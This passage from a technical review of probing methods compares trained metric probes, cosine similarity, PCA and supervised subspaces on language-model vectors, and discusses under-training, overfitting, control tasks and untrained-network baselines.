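| Llama 7B, 2 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| OPT 30B, 44 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

For BERT-large and GPT-2 large, the full-width and unprojected scores are within 0.02 of each other at every layer in the tables. The full-width score is higher than the unprojected score at every layer of T5-large and at layer 2 of Llama 7B, so training the map helped in those cases.

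OPT 30B shows a different problem. A full-width probe can always match the unprojected score, because its map could be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. At layer 44, however, the trained map scores 0.11 below the unprojected score. An untrained random map would have scored close to 0.49, so training must have made this map's ordering worse. Llama 7B's upper layers show smaller drops of the same kind.

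For BERT and GPT-2, the full-width probe's test score is close to its starting value, but this is weaker evidence than it seems that training left the probe's map unchanged. A full-width probe has far more independent parameters than there are STS training pairs, so it could fit those pairs through small changes to many parameters, which might hardly affect the distances between new sentences. The probe could then memorise its training data while its test score stayed near the starting value. Training scores would distinguish a probe that had memorised its data from one that had barely changed, but the paper reports only test scores.

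### The case for under-training

Nikolaev and Padó trained with the AdamW optimiser at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. AdamW usually changes each entry of M by no more than about the learning rate per step. With batches of 32 pairs, for example, ten passes through the data take about 1,800 steps, so an entry can move by about 0.018. Entries typically start at about that size if the researchers kept PyTorch's default starting values. A run that stops at the first opportunity would therefore stay fairly close to its random start, while a run of 300 passes could move 30 times as far.

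The same limit applies at k = 64, where the probes did well, so the small learning rate can't fully explain the drop in score. Wide maps would also have to learn more slowly than narrow ones or stop sooner. *Improved Global Guarantees for the Nonconvex Burer–Monteiro Factorization via Rank Overparameterization* (Zhang, 2022) gives a reason to expect slower learning. When a matrix has more dimensions than the solution needs, gradient descent no longer reduces the error by a constant factor at each step.

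A single entry m shows why. Suppose m contributes m² to a squared distance. If the target is 1, the squared error is (m² − 1)², and at m = 0.9 the slope has magnitude 0.68. If the entry is surplus, its target is 0 and the error is m⁴, so at m = 0.1 the slope is only 0.004. Both entries are 0.1 away from their best value, but gradient descent takes a much smaller step on the surplus one. AdamW rescales its steps, which may reduce this effect.

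Zhang's paper also helps with interpreting a high training loss. Write s for the squared projected distance ‖M(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖². The STS loss is then

(√s − l)² = s − 2l√s + l²

This is a convex function of s, meaning that its graph never curves downwards, and s is a weighted sum of the entries of MᵀM, so it is also convex in MᵀM. Zhang cites a known result that smooth losses with this property have no local minimum worse than the best solution when M is full-width. The STS loss is smooth except where a projected distance is exactly zero. So if a full-width STS probe has a higher training loss than a narrow one, its training has probably not finished. The result doesn't cover the triplet and cosine-pair losses, which are not convex in MᵀM.

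The falls are also abrupt, which suggests a problem with training. At k = 128, RoBERTa-large scores 0.75 at layer 12, 0.58 at layer 14 and 0.74 at layer 16. At the last layer, its score drops from 0.74 to 0.52 between 512 and 1,024 dimensions, although the number of independent parameters grows by only a third. Overfitting usually sets in more gradually, but a stopping rule can produce a jump because a run either gets past a flat stretch or ends there.

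Flat stretches are common in problems of this type. *Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (2025) analyses an idealised form of gradient descent that approximates a matrix by a product of two factors, much like MᵀM. It shows that, from a small enough starting matrix, training learns the components one after another, each in a short burst. If more than ten passes separated two bursts, Nikolaev and Padó's rule would end the run. Nobody has checked whether this happened to their probes.

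Under-training a probe can produce most of the apparent difference between two representations. In *Large Reported CHB-MIT Adaptation Gains Disappear with Pretrained Encoders and Matched Probes*, Johny and Sankoorikal (2026) tested whether extra training on unlabelled recordings improves BIOT, a network for electrical brain signals. They trained linear probes to detect seizures from the vectors of the original and adapted networks. With fixed settings and ten passes of training, the adapted network's AUC on one dataset was 0.092 higher than the original's. They then tried 30 combinations of learning rate and weight penalty for each network, with up to 500 passes. The original network's AUC rose from 0.513 to 0.736, and the adapted network's advantage shrank to 0.017.

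Johny and Sankoorikal also found that BIOT's vectors were 3.5 to 11 times larger with random weights than with pretrained ones. A fixed learning rate has more effect on a probe's output when the vectors are larger, so training every probe with the same recipe can favour one network over another. Vector length could similarly explain why T5's wide maps trained well and BERT's did not, since the STS loss pushes distances towards values between 0 and 1 whatever the vectors' original scale. Rescaling each model's vectors to the same average length before training would test this.

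### The case for overfitting

The probe for a model like RoBERTa-large already has 11 independent parameters per training pair at k = 64, and it has 91 at full width.

Theory suggests that learning a metric generally takes more data as the number of dimensions grows. *Metric Learning in an RKHS* (Tatli, Chen and colleagues, 2025) derives how many triplet judgements are enough to learn a metric that also works on new items. The number grows as d² for an unrestricted metric on d dimensions (about a million for d = 1,024, up to a constant factor), but roughly as k² log k for a metric confined to k directions, if the training procedure favours such metrics. In the paper's simulations of a non-linear metric, reaching 70% accuracy took about 1,000 triplets when the true metric had rank 2 and about 5,000 when it had rank 10. *Sample Complexity of Learning Mahalanobis Distance Metrics* (Verma and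 Branson, 2015) proved earlier that the amount of data needed grows with the dimension unless the data have a simpler structure.

But a large number of parameters did not always lower the scores of Nikolaev and Padó's probes. T5-large has vectors of the same width as BERT-large and RoBERTa-large, and the researchers used the same training pairs for all three models, yet T5-large's full-width score is within 0.02 of its best at every layer listed. For Llama 7B at layer 2, the full-width metric has about 8.4 million independent parameters and gives the best score of any dimension.

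Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Spectral Overfitting in Noisy Linear Probing of Pretrained Representations*, produced a fall that did come from overfitting. They trained linear classifiers on the vectors of 5,000 photographs, some of which they had deliberately mislabelled. They reduced the dimension by keeping only the directions in which the vectors vary most, rather than by learning a projection. With 40% wrong labels, a classifier on all 1,280 dimensions of EfficientNet-B0 reached 49.0% accuracy on correctly labelled test images, while one on about 60 dimensions reached 85.0%. With correct training labels, the classifier on all 1,280 dimensions did best, at 88.8%.

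For another network, ResNet-18, the gap between training and test accuracy was 21.7 points at full width and 4.1 points with 40 dimensions. The wider classifier used its extra directions to fit the wrong labels. Randomly chosen directions also gave much of the benefit, so part of the benefit came from having fewer directions.

Wang and Zhang eliminated the fall without removing any dimensions by tuning the penalty on large weights. For EfficientNet-B0, the tuned classifier on all dimensions reached 85.9%, slightly more than the best classifier on fewer dimensions. STS ratings are probably much less noisy than Wang and Zhang's labels, 40% of which were wrong, so we can't infer much about Nikolaev and Padó's probes from the size of this effect.

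The accuracy of Hewitt and Manning's grammar probes levelled off as dimensions were added and didn't fall, which confirms that a full-width map need not do worse. They used a learning rate of 0.001, a hundred times Nikolaev and Padó's, and cut it to a tenth when the development loss stopped improving. They also had far more training data, because a 20-word sentence supplies 190 distances. Either difference could explain why their accuracy didn't fall.

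Under-training seems the better explanation for the abrupt falls in BERT and RoBERTa. In the upper layers of OPT 30B and Llama 7B, where the trained maps scored worse than using no map, overfitting or a conflict between the loss and the score is more likely. Neither conclusion is secure without the training scores.

### A procedure for telling them apart

Four checks on the same frozen vectors can separate the two main explanations.

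| Check | Result that suggests under-training | Result that suggests overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Plot training and test scores against k | Both fall | The training score holds or rises while the test score falls |
| Start the wide map from the trained narrow one | The test score stays at the narrow map's level | The training loss keeps falling and the test score drops |
| Raise the learning rate and train for longer | The test score rises towards the narrow map's | The test score peaks early, then drops |
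| Penalise the norm or rank of M | The test score doesn't improve | The test score improves although the training fit gets worse |

The first plot should show the training loss as well as the training score. If the wide map has a lower loss than the narrow one but a worse Spearman correlation on the same training pairs, then a lower loss does not mean a better score, and longer training may lower the score further.

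If the wide map starts as the narrow map with rows of exact zeros added, training never changes those rows. A row m contributes (m·v)² to the squared length of a projected vector v, and the gradient of this with respect to m is 2(m·v)v, which is zero when m is zero. Filling the new rows with very small random numbers instead lets them change. The researcher also has to continue training past the usual stopping point, since early stopping may return the starting map.

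A full-width map can instead start from the identity matrix. For a probe like Nikolaev and Padó's, the score before training is then exactly the unprojected score. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) starts from the identity when training probes to identify words from a model's vectors, and adds a small penalty for moving away from it. Recording how far M has moved, relative to its starting size, would show directly whether training had barely changed it.

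The search over learning rates has to be wide enough to include the best one. In Johny and Sankoorikal's larger search, 428 of the 1,010 selected probes used the highest learning rate available, so an even higher one might have done better. They point out that early stopping doesn't prove that training has converged. As a further check, they fitted logistic regressions, whose loss is convex, until the gradient was almost zero. None of their eight comparisons using these probes demonstrated an improvement from adaptation, although three were too imprecise to rule out a sizeable one.

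One can also measure separability without training a probe. *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chun, Polo and Chung, 2026) uses manifold capacity, which for two classes is 2/N, where N measures how many random dimensions are needed to separate them with a flat boundary. This method requires no learning rate, penalty or stopping rule. But capacity does not replace a probe's score. In the paper's experiments, the capacity for an intermediate answer rose just before the model wrote that answer and then fell, while probe accuracy stayed high.

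For the last check, an ordinary penalty on M's squared entries already discourages high rank. The sum of these squares equals the sum of the eigenvalues of MᵀM, which is its nuclear norm. Tatli and colleagues limit this norm to encourage low-rank metrics, and Limisiewicz and Mareček discourage high rank more directly by penalizing stretch factors. Nikolaev and Padó's probes probably had almost no such regularization. With AdamW's default weight decay, batches of 32 and their learning rate, the entries would shrink by only about 0.5% over 300 passes.

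Testing a single penalty strength is not enough, because too strong a penalty also lowers the score. *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm* (2026) reports this for a probe that reads a count from a language model's vectors. The probe's accuracy on held-out data rose from 0.633 with no penalty to 0.671 with a weak one, then fell when the penalty became too strong.

Such a sweep can also show that the penalty is probably not the cause of a change in accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports a sudden rise in probe accuracy between layers 8 and 9 of TabPFNv2, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The researchers refitted the probe on 45 datasets at five penalty strengths, the largest 10,000 times the smallest. The rise was between 0.29 and 0.32 every time, which is good evidence that it comes from the representation and not from the penalty.

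## When unprojected cosine similarity and a trained probe disagree

Taking cosines between the original vectors, without a projection, avoids these training problems. It requires no learning rate or stopping rule, and there is nothing to overfit. But the result depends mostly on the directions in which the vectors are largest, which may be unrelated to the property under study.

Principal component analysis (PCA) is a compromise between unprojected cosine similarity and a trained probe. It projects the vectors but, unlike the trained probes in the previous sections, chooses the projection without using labels. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A 10-dimensional PCA projection keeps the first 10 of these directions, called components.

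### A two-dimensional example

The four sentences in the earlier example have the vectors (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and a linear probe predicts the property from the second entry alone. The cosine is 0.98 between (10, 1) and (10, −1), which differ in the property, and −0.98 between (10, 1) and (−10, 1), which share it. A classifier that gives each sentence the label of its nearest neighbour by cosine would get all four wrong.

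Reducing the vectors to one dimension with PCA makes the problem worse, because PCA keeps the first entry, whose variance is 100, and discards the second, whose variance is 1. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) then become the same point, so no classifier can separate them. A projection chosen using the labels would keep the second entry instead.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi found a similar imbalance in Llama 3.1 8B (*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, 2026). They trained linear probes at layer 25 of 32 to tell true statements from false ones. For sums such as "37 + 15 = 52", the probe's direction accounted for 1.01% of the variance, while the highest-variance direction at right angles to it accounted for 32.56%. True and false sums still formed separate groups. For statements that joined two facts about cities, the probe's direction accounted for more of the variance than the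 other direction, 29.30% against 18.46%. Cosine similarity could therefore work well for one type of true statement and badly for another, even in the same layer.

A small share of variance also does not determine how readable a property is. For statements about how many of five cities are in a given country, the probe's direction accounted for 1.12% of the variance, about the same as for sums. But true and false statements overlapped almost completely in a plot of the vectors, and the probe's AUC was only 0.82.

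### Personas in three chat models

Sun and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the three options by testing how well a chat model's vectors identify the persona it is playing. They wrote 30 personas that varied in formality, expertise, emotion and field of interest. Each persona took part in four dialogues on each of five topics, giving 600 dialogues per model, with 15 replies in each. The researchers recorded the last token's vector just before the model began each reply.

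They compared four ways of identifying the persona:

- **Linear probe.** A logistic regression gives each of the 30 personas a score.
- **Cosine neighbours.** The 10 training vectors with the highest cosines vote for their personas, and closer neighbours count for more.
- **Supervised subspace.** The same vote takes place after a projection to the 10 directions that matter most in the trained probe's weights.
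- **PCA subspace.** The same vote takes place after a projection to the first 10 principal components.

Cross-validation kept each dialogue entirely in the training half or the test half, so no method could succeed by recognising another turn of the same dialogue. The researchers also fitted both projections only on training data. The table shows the AUC for each method at the deepest layer they tested. With shuffled labels, the AUC was 0.5.

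| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine neighbours, original vectors | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine neighbours, supervised subspace | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine neighbours, PCA subspace | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The linear probe shows that Qwen and Mistral represent the persona, although less clearly than Llama does. A researcher who used only unprojected cosine similarity might conclude that they hardly represent it.

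Part of the gap between the probe and the cosine neighbours may come from the scoring. With 10 neighbours, at least 20 of the 30 personas get no votes and so score zero. AUC counts a tie as half, so these zeros pull it towards 0.5, while logistic regression gives every persona a graded score. The three neighbour methods all have this problem, so comparing them with each other is fairer.

In that comparison, the supervised subspace beats the original vectors by 0.138, 0.105 and 0.135, which closes 59–69% of the gap to the probe. PCA with the same number of dimensions falls slightly below the original vectors in all three models, and no other number of components the researchers tried, from 1 to 50, gave an improvement. Reducing the number of dimensions therefore doesn't explain the supervised gain. The supervised subspace might have done better still if the researchers had trained it directly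 on cosines, as the cosine-pair loss does, instead of taking it from a classifier.

Every combination of persona and topic appears in both the training and test halves, so the results don't show whether any of the methods would recognise a persona on a new topic.

### The contrast with sentiment

Sun and colleagues then ran the same methods on SST-5, a dataset of single sentences in five sentiment classes. For comparison, they used the personas' emotions, which also have five classes. The table shows how much better the supervised subspace did than the original vectors.

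| Task | Llama | Qwen | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona's emotion | +0.095 | +0.130 | +0.154 |
| Persona's emotion, about 1,000 vectors | +0.081 | +0.046 | +0.077 |
| SST-5 sentiment | −0.024 | +0.013 | −0.063 |

The gain disappears or turns negative on SST-5, so projecting with labels doesn't always help. This task also left less room for improvement, since the linear probe beat unprojected cosine by only 0.029 to 0.091. The persona task has about 9,000 vectors and SST-5 has 1,000, so the middle row uses equal amounts of data to test whether this explains the difference in gains. The persona gains shrink but remain larger than those on SST-5.

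Both tasks have five classes, so the researchers conclude that the number of classes can't explain the contrast. But in the emotion task, each emotion belongs to about six personas, and every persona appears in both halves of the data. A probe can therefore predict the emotion by recognising the persona, without learning anything about emotion in general. SST-5 has no such groups of related texts. Splitting the emotion data by persona, so that the probe is tested on new personas, would make the comparison fairer.

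### The failed criteria

Before running the study, Sun and colleagues set thresholds for how stable their results should be over a dialogue. Two of these criteria failed for at least one model:

- **The supervised gain should change by at most 0.05 between the first and fifteenth turns.** It changed by 0.053 in Llama, 0.008 in Qwen and 0.017 in Mistral.
- **The AUC within a fixed supervised subspace should change by at most 0.03.** It fell from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral, and stayed at 0.643 in Qwen.

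Llama fails the first criterion by a tiny margin, and the passes by Qwen and Mistral are less reassuring than they look. At the first turn, the supervised gain was +0.089 in Llama but −0.005 in Qwen and −0.003 in Mistral. In Qwen and Mistral it barely changed after that, so it was still close to zero at the fifteenth turn. These two models show the gains of more than 0.1 in the main results only when the researchers pool vectors from all the turns.

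The supervised subspace most likely fails to beat unprojected cosine because it has too little training data. At a single turn, each half of the data has only about 10 vectors per persona, which is very few for choosing directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions. So this result doesn't show that cosine already captures everything.

The gap between the supervised and PCA subspaces can also mislead. For Mistral at the first turn, the supervised subspace did no better than the original vectors, so the whole gap of 0.074 came from PCA doing worse than those vectors.

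The researchers list several other limits. They tested three models of similar size and one set of personas, and recorded vectors only at the last token before each reply. They did not test whether the persona information affects what the models write. Their dialogues also differ from the SST-5 sentences in several ways at once, including the system prompt and the number of turns, so they can't tell which difference matters.

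### When PCA loses little

PCA works well when the property lies along the directions of largest variance. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) probed for the difference between rhetorical questions and genuine requests for information. One probe used the direction between the average vectors of the two classes, and keeping only the first 64 principal components changed its AUC by less than one percentage point.

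Yao and colleagues therefore also used 64 components for their logistic regression and support vector machine. They argue that the 64th component holds well under 1% of the variance, so later components are unlikely to add much. This argument is unsafe because thousands of small components can together hold a large share of the variance, and in Llama, a direction that represents whether a sum is true holds only about 1%. The difference between class averages is also a poor test of what PCA removes, because it does not suppress large directions that carry noise. A trained classifier does, so it can make more use of small directions. The safest check is to run each type of probe with and without PCA.

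### Nearly orthogonal vectors with similar results

Cosine similarity can also miss what two representations of the same sentence have in common. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (Nastase and Merlo, 2025) compared two common sentence representations, the average of the token vectors and the vector of the special CLS token, in BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Electra. In Electra and DeBERTa, the two vectors for the same sentence were almost orthogonal, with a cosine close to 0, while in RoBERTa they were close together.

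The researchers then trained linear probes on 216 language tasks. The average scores on the semantic tasks were:

| Model | Cosine between the two vectors | Token average | CLS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electra | Near 0 | 0.474 | 0.460 |
| DeBERTa | Near 0 | 0.436 | 0.373 |
| RoBERTa | High | 0.468 | 0.386 |

Electra's vectors gave similar results despite being nearly orthogonal. RoBERTa's results differed quite a bit from each other, even though its vectors are similar. The averages understate these differences because they include many tasks, such as those about word senses, on which both versions have the same score to three decimals. The choice of sentence vector presumably doesn't affect those tasks.

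Similar scores could still come from different information. To check this, Nastase and Merlo trained a small neural network on one kind of vector and tested it on the other. The network had to pick, from eight sentences, the one with the same sequence of phrases as a given sentence. For Electra, training on CLS vectors and testing on averages gave an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.971, and the reverse gave 0.999, so the two kinds of vector must encode this structure in much the same way. For DeBERTa, the same tests gave 0.130 and 0.174, hardly better than guessing. But the network also did badly when trained and tested on the same kind of DeBERTa vector, so the low scores don't show that the two kinds encode the structure differently.

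Large entries that only show whether a vector is an average or a CLS vector would explain Electra's results. Suppose two sentences have the averages (10, 0, 1) and (10, 0, −1) and the CLS vectors (0, 10, 1) and (0, 10, −1). The cosine between the two vectors for the same sentence is 0.01, yet a probe that reads the third entry works on both kinds. Subtracting the mean of each kind before taking cosines would test this explanation. In the example, it would raise the cosine to 1.

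The reverse can happen too, as it may have in RoBERTa. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, 0) have a cosine of 0.995, but only the first has a nonzero second entry.

Researchers also use the cosine similarity between a model's vectors and a target to check whether training has worked. In *Cosine Misleads*, Zhang, Fang and Liang (2026) trained five versions of a vision-language model that produces a few internal vectors before it answers a question about an image. Training pulls these vectors towards a representation of the relevant part of the image. Across the five versions, accuracy on a visual search test had a correlation of −0.94 with the vectors' cosine similarity to this target and +0.98 with the accuracy of a linear probe for the answer.

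This contrast is less striking than it looks because the researchers measured the cosine at the internal vectors but trained the probe at the position where the model produces its answer. A probe at the internal vectors had a correlation of only +0.20 with accuracy. The five versions also form two groups. Three have cosines of 0.46 to 0.56 and accuracies of about 70–72%, and two have cosines of about 0.77 and an accuracy of 57.1%. Within the group of three, accuracy rises slightly with cosine. More convincingly, replacing or corrupting the internal vectors changed accuracy by at most about four percentage points. The models hardly used these vectors, so how close the vectors were to the target had little effect on the answer.

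### Dominant dimensions and their corrections

Researchers have known for years that a few large directions can distort cosine similarity. In *All-but-the-Top* (2017), Mu and Viswanath proposed correcting word vectors by subtracting their average and removing the largest principal components. According to *Unsupervised Post-processing of Word Vectors via Conceptor Negation* (2018), their reasoning was that these components mostly reflect how common a word is, not what it means.

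Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured the problem in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. The cosine of x and y is a sum with one term for each dimension i:

xᵢyᵢ / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Averaging each term of the cosine over many random pairs of words shows how much each dimension contributes. In two layers of XLNet, one of the 768 dimensions supplied about 99% or more of the average cosine.

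A dimension like this could have a large but constant value, which would raise all cosines without changing their order much. To test this, the researchers removed the most dominant dimension and compared the cosines before and after. The new cosines explained only 4.6% of the variance in the old ones in BERT's layer 11 and 2.8% in XLNet's last layer, so which words counted as similar had depended largely on one dimension. Yet setting the dominant dimensions of GPT-2 and XLNet to zero in the last layer barely changed the models' predictions.

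Timkey and van Schijndel then tested four corrections by how well the resulting similarities matched human ratings of word pairs.

| Correction | What it does | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean | Removes constant offsets | Last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant dimensions also vary widely |
| Standardisation | Subtracts the mean and divides each entry by its standard deviation | Early layers of BERT |
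| All-but-the-top | Subtracts the mean and removes the largest components | Last layers of RoBERTa and GPT-2 |
| Ranking | Replaces each entry by its rank within the vector | Often helped less than standardisation or all-but-the-top |

Standardisation worked best overall. After standardisation, the last layers of these networks matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, so the apparent decline in quality in the last layers came largely from the similarity measure.

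The problem persists in newer models, but its size varies. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the largest single dimension accounts for about 9% of the variance on average, ranging from 1% to 17% across models. Li and Subramani (2025) found more extreme cases in *Model Internal Sleuthing*. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a very small number of principal components together explained 90–95% of the variance, but linear probes could still read grammatical features such as tense and number from these layers. The largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B reached about 8,000, compared with 30–40 in Llama 3 8B.

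These corrections did not help with the personas. Subtracting the mean changed the cosine neighbours' AUC by less than 0.005, and removing up to 25 principal components either left it unchanged or lowered it slightly. Sun and colleagues don't report testing standardised vectors with all their dimensions, but standardising the vectors before PCA gave no gain, so standardisation alone seems unlikely to close the gap.

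Removing dominant dimensions may not be enough. Suppose a vector has 1,000 independent entries of equal variance, and one of them encodes the property as +1 or −1. Sharing the property raises the expected cosine between two vectors by only about 0.002, while the other entries make the cosine vary randomly with a standard deviation of about 0.03. Cosine therefore hardly reflects the property even though no dimension dominates, while a linear classifier can read it perfectly. Corrections make the directions more equal in size, but they don't select the ones that matter for a given question, and removing the largest components deletes the property if it lies there.

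Researchers can safely standardise a stored copy of the vectors for analysis because this doesn't change the model. However, it doesn't show that the model could do without the dimensions they shrink. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) argues that very large values help networks rescale their other features, and that removing these values harms the model.

### What each method supports

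| Method | What a high score supports | What a low score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine on the original vectors | Inputs that share the property tend to point in similar directions | Smaller directions may encode the property |
| Cosine after PCA | The property affects the directions with the most variance | The discarded directions may encode it |
| Cosine in a supervised subspace | A few directions, chosen with labels, group new inputs by the property | Training may have failed, or the property may need more directions |
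| Linear probe | A weighted sum can read the property from new vectors | A non-linear probe, or more training data, might succeed |

Sun and colleagues recommend reporting all four scores, because the pattern across them is more informative than any one score. If the linear probe and the supervised subspace do well while unprojected cosine and PCA do badly, the property probably lies in a few low-variance directions. If only the linear probe does well, the property may be spread over more directions than the subspace has, or there may be too little data to find those directions.

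A property that cosine similarity does not reveal may still be encoded, and the network may still use it. Each layer multiplies its input by learned matrices, which can amplify a direction with 1% of the variance just as a probe can. Vectors that share a property do not have to be close together for the network to use it.

However, the low score is the relevant one for a search system that ranks documents by the cosine of their original vectors. The system won't reliably match documents on a shared property that hardly affects their cosine, even if a probe can detect that property well.

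## Checking a probe result against controls and reference points

A probe can score well on held-out data for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. The probe may have memorised labels for individual words, it might have scored just as well on an untrained network, or the labels may be predictable from the input text alone. Researchers have a check for each possibility, and some of these checks also show whether a probe has more dimensions than it needs or a loss that rewards a shortcut.

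### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for memorisation by training the same probe again on random labels. For part-of-speech tagging, they gave each distinct word one of the 45 tags at random, choosing common tags more often, and kept it the same throughout, so "run" might be tagged as an adjective in every sentence. No network could have learned these labels from text, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones.

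With newspaper text and vectors from the first layer of ELMo, the results in percent were:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The larger neural network, which has one hidden layer, beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on the real labels. It can also memorise most of the random labels, so this gain is weak evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech in a non-linear way. The network's errors are another reason for doubt, because it often tagged singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of being a name and of being plural, which a linear probe is less able to do.

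Limiting the linear probe to 10 dimensions lowers its score by 0.2 points on the real labels and 7.2 points on the random ones, so the dimensions beyond the tenth mostly added room for memorising. A researcher can look for this kind of cutoff by varying the number of dimensions, k, with each set of labels. Above the cutoff, the score on the real labels stays flat while the score on the random labels still rises.

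The usual comparison of training and test scores can miss this kind of memorisation. Most words in the test set also occur in the training set, so memorised labels still work. This may be why dropout, which reduces overfitting by randomly switching off parts of a probe during training, did not reduce memorisation in the tagging network. With 40% dropout, the network's accuracy on random labels rose from 92.8% to 93.4%. Smaller hidden layers and penalties on large weights made probes more selective, but only at some settings.

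Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. With the linear probe, Hewitt and Liang's results were:

| Vectors | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layer on ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The probe is more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second. The first layer is closer to the input, so words may be easier to identify there, and knowing the word is often enough to guess its part of speech. If so, the second layer could represent parts of speech just as well despite its lower accuracy. Hewitt notes in *Designing and Interpreting Probes*, a blog post about the work, that the result does not confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question".

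Selectivity figures for different tasks are not comparable, because some controls are easier than others. In Hewitt and Liang's control for finding the linked word, each word always attaches to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. The neural network scored 93.0% on this control and 92.3% on the real task, so its selectivity was −0.7.

### Control accuracy also depends on the representation

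In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran a part-of-speech control on GPT-2, once with trained weights and once with random weights. If accuracy on the control's random labels measured only the probe's capacity to memorise, it would be the same in both runs.

| Method | Trained: real | Trained: control | Random weights: real | Random weights: control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 89.6 | 48.8 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
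| Neural network | 94.0 | 69.6 | 47.9 | 45.7 |
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 13.1 | 7.7 |

In the third method, the researchers put trainable vectors in front of the input and read the tag from GPT-2's next-token prediction instead of using a separate probe.

Control accuracy falls with random weights under all three methods. Because the vectors can't contain the random labels, a probe has to memorise a label for each word and use the vectors to identify the word. Control accuracy therefore reflects both the probe's ability to memorise and how easily it can distinguish words by their vectors.

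The choice of check changes which method looks best. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, at 19.8 points compared with 40.8 for logistic regression. But prompting ranks first if methods are compared by how much their accuracy on the real labels drops when an untrained GPT-2 replaces the trained one. The drop is 81 points for prompting, 51 for logistic regression and 46 for the neural network.

The objection matters most when a study compares layers or models, because words may be easier to recognise in one than in another. When two probes use the same vectors, a difference in control accuracy must come from the probes or their training, so selectivity remains a reasonable guide to the choice of k. Prompting is also unusual because its trainable vectors change what GPT-2 computes, so random weights may stop the method itself from working.

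### Untrained networks as a baseline

Another common check is to run the same probe on a network with the same architecture but random weights. Only the difference between the two scores is attributed to training.

A probe's accuracy on a trained layer can be very close to its accuracy on an untrained one. In Hewitt and Liang's comparison, the linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on the untrained layer, and the neural network did slightly better on the untrained one (97.1% against 97.0%). But when the labels were random, the linear probe could memorise 75.7% of them from the untrained layer and only 65.2% from the trained one, so the untrained layer's score probably depends more on recognising words. This suggests that the second layer learned more about parts of speech than the small difference in accuracy implies.

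A researcher also has to decide which weights to randomise. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised only the layer above them, so comparing the trained network with their baseline isolates what it learned about context. Li and colleagues randomised all of GPT-2, which gives a much lower baseline, and the comparison then measures the effect of all the training, including what the model learned in its word vectors.

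Untrained networks can score well simply because of their size, as Kutluozen and colleagues showed for two-dimensional positions. They also give a bound on how many random features, or random functions of the input, are enough. If the property has n coordinates, a weighted sum of d features can recover it with a mean squared error of at most ε, except with probability δ, once

d ≥ nK²R² / (εδ)

where K limits the size of each feature and R measures how complicated the property is as a function of the input. Halving the permitted error takes at most twice as many features.

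For complicated properties, the required width may be far beyond that of real networks. Even with a tuned penalty, the linear probe for positions in drawings reached an R² of only 0.66 on the untrained DINOv3 model, against 0.91 on the trained one. (R² is the share of the target's variance that the predictions account for.)

### Three further tests

Kutluozen and colleagues propose three tests that a network can fail even when a linear probe succeeds. They checked the tests in their simulation with random points in a square. The network had 1,024 hidden units and took as input 256 random cosine waves computed from each point's position. They left one version of the network untrained, trained one to report the position, and trained another on the same task with a penalty on large weights.

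The first test reverses the regression and predicts the vectors from the property. Suppose a vector has n entries that hold the property, each with a variance of 1, and m unrelated entries with a variance of s². The forward probe reads the property perfectly, but the reverse R² is

n / (n + ms²)

With n = 2, m = 8 and s² = 1, the score is 0.2. It therefore falls when most of the vector's variance is unrelated to the property.

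In the second test, the researchers keep only as many principal components as the property has coordinates and rescale them to equal variance. The score is the share of these components' variance that the property predicts linearly. The third test measures transfer. In the simulation, the researchers trained the probe on points within 0.8 of the centre and tested how well it predicted the positions of points further out.

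| Network | Linear probe | Reverse | Leading components | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Trained | 1.00 | 0.79 | Close to 1 | 1.00 |
| Trained with penalty | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reverse test separates the networks most clearly. The results of the other two tests depend on the network's width. With 64 hidden units instead of 1,024, the untrained network's score for the leading components is 0.31. The penalty shows that a linear probe can fail to distinguish two networks even when their geometries differ.

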